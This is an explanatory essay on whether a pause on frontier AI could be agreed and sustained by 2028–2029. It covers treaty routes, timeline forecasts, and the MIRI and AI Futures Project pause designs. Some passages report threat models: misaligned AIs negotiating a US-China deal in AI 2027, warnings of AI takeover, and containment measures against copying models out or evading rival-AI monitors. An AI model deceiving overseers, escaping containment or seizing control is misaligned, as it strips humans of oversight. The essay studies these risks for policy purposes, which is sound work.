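# Can a pause on frontier AI be agreed and sustained within two or three years?

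## What counts as a pause, and what has to happen for one to hold?

A pause on frontier AI would stop developers from making the most capable AI models more capable, while existing models stay in use and safety research continues. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. Which models count therefore changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is far behind the frontier in December 2026. Some forecasters expect AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything by about 2030. If they are right, governments that want to stop before that point have two or three years to agree on a pause and put it into effect.

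Most plans for a pause set the limit in terms of compute, meaning the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. Officials can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. Most researchers also treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting model is, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

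Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, and it has partly begun. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its next generation.

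### Four measures that people call a pause

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, gives the clearest example of a pause. It called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies could still have sold GPT-4, and researchers could have kept making existing systems more accurate and easier to understand.

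Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities without halting it. In Amodei's version, it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies may train stronger models, but they must take enough time to align them (roughly, to make them pursue what their developers intend) and add safeguards. Outside evaluators must confirm that they have done both. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the same essay, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that developers can build it safely.

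In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Because the ban covers only superintelligence itself, a company could obey it and still train a stronger model every few months, provided it stopped in time. But nobody can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. A government enforcing the ban would therefore probably have to stop frontier training some distance short of that point, which would turn the ban into a pause.

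Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress passes laws on the safety of AI products, on sharing the economic gains with workers, and on electricity bills and the environment. Companies could still train stronger models in the data centers they already have, so the bill would affect the frontier only later, as the supply of compute tightened. The bill's findings quote the 2023 letter at length and list Amodei among the industry leaders who have called for "regulation and reasonable pauses", though he had endorsed only pacing, saying he would favor trying to slow down if other countries did the same.

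New York already has a moratorium on some data center permits. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stops state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers drawing 50 megawatts or more (SiliconANGLE, *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). The order exempts applications the state had already deemed complete.

### One country or several

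A pause can be national, binding one country's laboratories, or international, binding those of every country that joins. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that a national pause could come first and a treaty could follow. It says a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would stop cutting-edge development because China and everyone else "seem pretty far behind". The group also points to the narrow chip supply chain, in which only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, only TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and only Nvidia designs the most advanced AI processors. A few governments could therefore restrict what everyone else can buy. Sanders's bill, for example, would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

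Anthropic, by contrast, thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. The two sides disagree mostly about the size of the American lead. The United States could pause alone for a while and lose little if its lead is long, but whoever kept going would overtake it if the lead is short.

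### From a decision to a binding agreement

If an international pause took the form of a treaty, each government would first have to decide that it wanted a pause, and on what terms. Negotiators would then settle a text, and the states would adopt it. Adoption at an international conference takes a two-thirds vote unless the states choose another rule, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*.

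States then sign the treaty, but signing usually does not bind them to it. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that a state which signs subject to ratification takes on no positive obligations yet, though it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that rushed through an enormous training run between signing and ratifying would arguably breach that duty. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies. Before then, its government has time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, generally with no deadline. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must vote for a treaty.

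A treaty becomes binding on the date it enters into force. Negotiators commonly set that date by requiring a certain number of ratifications, sometimes including those of particular states. If a pause treaty required both the United States and China to ratify, either could delay its entry into force. Even an uncontroversial treaty can take years to enter into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, was adopted in 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

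Implementation means turning the agreement into domestic law, setting up regulators and issuing orders that companies obey. Verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement, has to run from the start of the pause to its end.

Governments in a hurry can skip some of these steps. In the United States, the president can conclude an executive agreement without the Senate's two-thirds vote. In an exchange of notes, two governments swap letters with the same text. According to the United Nations guide, they often choose this form for its speed and sometimes to avoid legislative approval. A *modus vivendi* is a temporary arrangement that the parties intend to replace with a fuller one. It never requires ratification, so it is perhaps the closest legal fit for an emergency pause between two capitals. In a political declaration, such as the Rio Declaration of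 1992, states announce shared aims but usually take on no legal duties, so there is nothing to ratify or bring into force.

Matched unilateral steps don't even require a common text. Each government announces its own halt on the understanding that the other will do the same. Such announcements can have legal weight. Egypt's 1957 declaration on running the Suez Canal, for example, counts as an international engagement, although Egypt issued it alone.

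Each of these routes still requires a political decision, implementation and verification. They also tend to be easier to leave, because a new president can usually reverse a predecessor's unilateral action without anyone else's agreement. On a smaller scale, New York Governor Hochul's order took effect as soon as she signed it, but it lasts a year at most. A state bill with stringent rules for data centers was still on its way to the governor on December 2, as Lauren Dalban reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026).

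### Window and duration

The window is the time left in which to start a pause. The two-year window runs from December 2026 to the end of 2028, about 25 months, and the three-year window runs to the end of 2029, about 37 months. Duration is how long the pause lasts once it has started. A pause succeeds only if governments can decide on, negotiate and implement it within the window, and then keep it in place for as long as its purpose requires.

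Some of the stages can run in parallel, so adding up their lengths makes the two-to-three-year window look tighter than it is. In an invented example, the political decision might take 6 months, negotiation 12, ratification 9 and implementation 12.

| How the stages run | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 6 + 12 + 9 + 12 = 39 | Misses both windows |
| Implementation alongside negotiation | 6 + 12 + 9 = 27 | Meets the three-year window only |
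| The same, with the treaty applied from signature | 6 + 12 = 18 | Meets both windows |

The second schedule depends on ministries drafting laws, registering chips and training inspectors while diplomats are still negotiating. They can do much of this early, though inspectors cannot know exactly what to look for until the parties have fixed the limits. The last schedule uses provisional application, under which states carry out a treaty before it formally binds them. A 1994 agreement on the deep seabed, for instance, provided for provisional application if it had not entered into force by November 16 of that year. This again makes the commitment weaker. A state that applies a treaty provisionally may stop at any time unless the text forbids it, the United Nations handbook notes, whereas a state that has ratified must follow the treaty's rules on withdrawal.

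Some preparation can begin before any political decision. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the U.S. government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. If those tools already existed, implementing a pause would take up less of the two or three years.

How long a pause must last depends on what it is for. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The 2025 superintelligence statement sets conditions but no end date, so the ban it describes might last for decades. A national pause is also limited by the country's lead over its rivals. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind,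 the West should pause for just under two years. If the safety work needed three years, a national pause would fail however soon it began.

The same essay describes why it is hard to decide when a pause should start. Alignment research goes better with advanced models to experiment on, which is a reason to wait until just before dangerous AI arrives. But nobody knows when that will be, and waiting uses up the time left to arrange a pause. One answer is to negotiate the pause early but not start it until later. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed something like this, in which developers would establish a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or stop, and would use it if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage.

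### The six-month pause of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter was the first public test of the idea. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and 31,810 people eventually signed. The signatories called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also had to admit that pranksters had added the names of some people who never signed, before checks were in place. No leading laboratory stopped training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

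Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought* reports that none of them would argue for the simple six-month version. Many had signed the letter, but to show support for a stronger or more careful plan. They expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would change nothing. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so capabilities might jump when training resumed (the "compute overhang" objection). The companies most likely to comply were also those that cared most about safety.

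The institute argued that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. It conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that the pause would at least channel political will. Looking back in 2026, Amodei objects that the extra time would have been of little use, because the models of 2023 could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to much effect. In Amodei's view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls current models, by contrast, "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

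## How much time do the forecasts leave?

The two best-known forecasts of very fast AI progress centered on 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a story with dated events, in April 2025. Kokotajlo's group has since revised its dates several times, first to later years and then back to 2027.

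### Two forecasts for 2027

In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extended trend lines, measuring growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computation used for training had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computation, added roughly another half, so "effective compute", which combines the two, grew about tenfold a year. For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expected two or perhaps three orders of magnitude from bigger clusters and one to three from algorithms. He settled on a total of about five, a 100,000-fold increase. He estimated that a jump of that size had separated GPT-2, which he likened to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he likened to a smart high-schooler.

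He added the gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them work as agents. He concluded it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Those models could then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would bring superintelligence by about the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner's main doubt was whether there would be enough training data. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), and the largest public scrape of the web held perhaps 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He wrote that progress would plateau without new methods, though he expected the laboratories to find some. He also acknowledged that the San Francisco insiders who shared his view might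 end up "an odd footnote in history".

Kokotajlo and colleagues also drew on trend extrapolations, along with war games and experience at OpenAI. In their scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029, and a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors. The team called 2027 the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later, because a forecast of this kind has a long tail of late dates and hardly any early ones. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing.

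Governments do not agree to stop first in either forecast. Aschenbrenner thought the United States had to win to preserve a liberal world order, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected the US and Chinese governments to realize within a few years what was coming, and the US government then to nationalize AI development. In the later chapters of *Situational Awareness*, he dates the US realization to about 2027 and says safety depends on a healthy lead, which would give the country time to check its models. The winner would set the terms of a nonproliferation regime afterwards.

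In *AI 2027*, the United States and China race to develop AI, and both cut corners on safety. The story splits in the autumn of 2027, after researchers at the leading American company find signs that their best model is misaligned. In the race ending, the company keeps using the model. The two governments reach a deal only in 2029, and misaligned AIs negotiate it. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts the model down and builds safer ones, and the governments reach a deal in July 2028. Both countries already have superhuman AI by then, so even in this more hopeful ending, no treaty pauses development before AI becomes superhuman.

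### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo and several of his co-authors now work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that aims to update its dates every quarter. The group tracks two main milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Top-expert-dominating AI, which comes later, is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

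The group's December 2025 model gave later dates than the scenario had. By April 2026 the forecasters had reversed about a year and a half of that delay, and in August they moved their dates a little earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

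The April shift came mostly from revised estimates about coding. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures the longest tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled human. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thinks a model must handle before it could replace a company's engineers, from three years to about one. The median forecasts for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier.

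*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method simple enough to check by hand. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Two other methods, based on METR's task lengths and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates.

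In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that quantitative progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI was early 2029 at the latest, less than two and a half years away.

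All of these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. The group made that condition explicit in August, after finding that its members had been treating it differently. The forecasts leave out regulation and voluntary restraint, so they estimate how much time remains if nobody slows down, but not how likely a slowdown is.

### The November revision

On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group called for an industry-wide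 pause followed by an international agreement, which it had already sketched in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the forecasters most. METR's staff estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

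The forecasters then projected forward in several ways. If progress continues at its recent rate, with no further help from automation, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in the staff's reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's 1.7, the median arrival date was February 2027.

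Nearly all of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The forecasters wrote quickly and warned of possible modeling errors. They also haven't worked out why their August model was so far off.

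On November 22, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Two straight lines fit the data, with a break in February 2026. Before the break the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

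*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user who posts as gw, suggests that the steep line in the loss data may show OpenAI catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the line should flatten again. Two broader indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, fit this reading because they show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis METR offered on December 5, that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain the mismatch. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model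 capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The loss data establish that OpenAI's base models improved very quickly in 2026, but they are little help in forecasting 2028.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that, on a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and that he wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better. His forecasts are for a loss of control rather than a level of skill, and that loss could come before any of the AI Futures Project's later milestones. Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who shares the alarm, is a little less sure of the dates. He thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher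 in 2027 is somewhat below even, and he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The case for more time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did. They reasoned that someone has to turn each new capability into products, organizations have to rearrange their work around them, and people who work in hospitals or on power grids have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments face a long series of ordinary regulatory problems, with no single date by which a pause must be in force.

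AI has since improved very fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The current argument for longer timelines therefore rests on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly, such as choosing a research direction. METR's November tests included some of these tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's employees judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

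*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most detailed reply to the November forecasts. Karthik Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, and then had second thoughts. One of them is that a superhuman AI researcher need not lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything, because a model may need data from other fields that only slow work in those fields can produce. Most of the disagreement between people with long and short timelines is about this step from AI research to other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about it, because METR studied the automation of AI research.

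Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large factor, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In one published model, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold.

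In informal polls, Anthropic's researchers put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, and published explanations of METR's result used a figure of seven. Tadepalli calculates that a company whose researchers really worked seven times faster would rather fire 98 percent of them than give up its best models. The numbers fit a rule in which making each researcher *k* times faster is worth having *k*² times as many of them, so about 2 percent of the staff (1/49) could do the same work. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of headcount. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10 to 12 percent. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much. Multiplying the compute effect by this labor effect gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range but well below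 its central estimate.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains the same acceleration differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic was simply getting the same one-time gain a year later, the new pace may hold without rising further.

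These objections are strong against a runaway acceleration in 2027 but weaker against an early date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because Lifland and colleagues arrive at 2027 just by extending the current pace, whatever caused it. Tadepalli's point about other fields is the objection that could give governments years more, and METR's results on judgment give it some support. The record of past forecasts suggests they have less time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

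Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures model, listed in METR's *Notes*, leaves clearly more than three years. In February 2026, it predicted that 99 percent of AI research would be automated around 2032. Kwa built it before METR had looked inside Anthropic.

### From dates to windows

Counting from December 2026, the forecasts compare as follows with the two windows, which close at the end of 2028 and of 2029.

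| Forecast | Date | Months away | Before the two-year window closes? | Before the three-year window closes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's August median, Automated Coder | November 2027 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues in November, 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI | By the end of 2027 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Halstead's August median, Automated Coder | January 2029 | 25 | No, by weeks | Yes |
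| Lifland's August median, Automated Coder | January 2030 | 37 | No | No, by weeks |
| Kwa's model, 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | 60 or so | No | No |

The quickest of the hypothetical schedules in the previous section takes 18 months, with the treaty applied from signature, and would end in mid-2028. That would probably be too late if the November forecasters are right, but it would be a year and a half before Lifland's August median.

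A median gives only even odds, though, and a government would want to know its chance of finishing in time. In his August forecast, for example, Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by January 2027, 50 percent by November 2027 and 90 percent by April 2030. Those dates are 5, 15 and 44 months from mid-August 2026. Each wait is about three times the one before, so the forecast closely fits a lognormal curve, a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the waiting time. Its median is 15 months and its standard deviation is about 0.85 in natural logarithms.

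A three-year process that starts now would end in December 2029, 40.5 months after the forecast. It has about a 12 percent chance of finishing before the Automated Coder arrives, because 40.5 months is about 1.2 standard deviations above the forecast's median of 15 months on a logarithmic scale (the logarithm of 40.5/15 is 0.99). If the whole curve moves one year later, the chance rises to 22 percent, and if it moves two years later, to 45 percent.

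| Median date for an Automated Coder | Chance that a two-year process finishes first | Chance that a three-year process finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 22% | 12% |
| November 2028 | 45% | 22% |
| November 2029 | 92% | 45% |

Moving the curve a year later helps exactly as much as shortening the process by a year, so the same numbers appear in both columns. For a three-year process, the second year of delay helps more than twice as much as the first because it moves the most probable part of the curve past the deadline. Lifland, who uses Kokotajlo's model with different parameters, gave the three-year process about even odds in August, compared with Kokotajlo's 12 percent.

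The arrival of an Automated Coder is also a strict deadline for starting a pause. A pause that began a few months later could still take effect before AI beat the experts at everything, provided the remaining steps took time. Kokotajlo's August median for a Superhuman AI Researcher fell around the end of 2028, so the middle row is the better guide for that milestone. His November forecast has since moved that median back into 2027. These curves all assume development at full speed, so pacing that delayed developers by a year would shift them just as a more cautious forecast does.

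## What pause agreements have been proposed?

Governments could save months of the two or three years by starting negotiations from an existing text. The best-known demand for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 call for a ban signed by tens of thousands of people. It would be of little use to negotiators because it contains no limit that an inspector could check and doesn't specify who would do the checking. Two research groups have since published much more detailed designs.

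### A halt enforced through chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by members of MIRI's governance team, contains a draft treaty showing what a ban could look like in practice. The treaty would stop AI capabilities from advancing, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

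The plan begins with the United States and China, the two countries at the frontier. The team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They would therefore found a coalition and then bring in all other countries, offering members security and access to AI infrastructure and threatening holdouts with sanctions.

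According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the founders would sit on an Executive Council that decides by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would track chips, supervise training runs and update the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report its code and data, get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and let the technical body watch the run and halt it if necessary. Nobody could train above 10²⁴. Post-training, the later stage that refines a base model, would have a lower ceiling of 10²³. OpenAI used more than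 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the main ceiling is less than a tenth of that. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a ceiling that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

AI capabilities would still rise under a fixed ceiling on training compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today, and in four years it would match one of 10²⁶. The treaty would therefore also require states to prohibit or supervise research on training methods that greatly raise capability or cut the compute required, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways of spreading training across many sites. Research on narrow uses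 such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but would have to learn about forbidden research largely from interviews and whistleblowers.

Every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen would pass the lower limit in a week but need two years to reach the upper limit. Several hidden clusters working together would reach it sooner, which is a good reason to restrict research on distributed training. Factories that make AI chips would have to operate under monitoring or close.

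A state accused of cheating would have five days to respond. If the Executive Council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could use targeted cyber or military force against anyone credibly trying to build superintelligence. They would have to explain their actions publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the project stopped. But because the council acts by consensus, either of the treaty's founders, the United States and China, could presumably block a finding against itself, so the treaty is better equipped to restrain third countries.

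MIRI expects governments to adopt all this in stages. First, the two countries would begin tracking their own chips, fund research on verification and jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and invite other countries to join only after these steps, testing the inspection methods together during the negotiations.

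The summary gives no dates for these stages. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They concede that it would give up the American lead and many of AI's benefits, and that the political will is missing. They also warn that new algorithms or more widely available hardware could make the treaty unworkable. A slow, staged approach leaves more time for that to happen.

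### A slowdown first and a pause later

The second design comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. *AI 2040: Plan A* is another year-by-year scenario, this time written as a recommendation. It assumes that the American government makes good choices, while every other country is meant to behave realistically. The forecasters put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours. Even if it does happen, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe is about 15 percent.

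In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. The project said on releasing the plan that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. An American president proposes the deal after several alarming incidents. China's leaders are also somewhat alarmed, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would improve their position. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them into data centers that each side can audit.

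Under Plan A, each country continues to regulate its own companies, but the companies have to publish how they design, train and align their models. MIRI's approach is almost the reverse, since it would keep dangerous research from spreading. Plan A requires publication so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices, and so that other companies and countries can catch up and nobody ends up controlling the only powerful AI.

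Training then continues under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise by the same amount at the same time. This stage is pacing, and it still transforms the economy in the scenario. Output grows by about 85 percent between 2032 and 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

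The pause itself begins in about 2035, when models match top human experts at nearly everything. The plan sets the pause at that level because the models should be capable enough to do alignment research but still weak enough for people to contain. They work in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies monitor them. Vast numbers of these models spend the next five years on alignment. In about 2040, once everyone is very confident in the results, the governments give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and development of superintelligence resumes.

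Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and wrote parts of the plan, says the restart comes so soon after this handover mainly for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would let them have that time. But he sees several reasons to hurry before the handover. Arms control deals tend to break down within a few decades. The group estimates that the missing 1.5 percent of chips could give a cheating government a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Hardware and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, neither side can be sure that the other isn't hiding one.

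| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | As soon as governments are willing | Deal in 2029, pause in about 2035 |
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads toward superintelligence | From 2029, rapid progress driven by automated AI research; from 2035, all progress beyond top-expert level |
| Duration | Possibly decades | About six years of pacing, then five of pause, or more if alignment is still unsolved |
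| End | Experts agree that alignment methods work, among other conditions | The parties are confident that their AIs are aligned |

A deal in 2029 would fall within three years but not two. It might also come too late for the story to work, since the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The group says it chose 2029 because a story needs dates, and that it would like to see something like the plan soon.

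Readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post debated the difference between the two designs. One feared that researchers who publish freely will eventually find an algorithm so efficient that it makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centers would then achieve little. Another replied that secrecy has the same weakness, because if only the US and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. A third would let algorithms improve and restrict the supply of chips instead, which might gain 15 to 30 years. One of the plan's authors granted that a decades-long shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". Those who favor the longer shutdown tend to think that alignment is much harder and that five years of help from expert-level AI would therefore not be enough.

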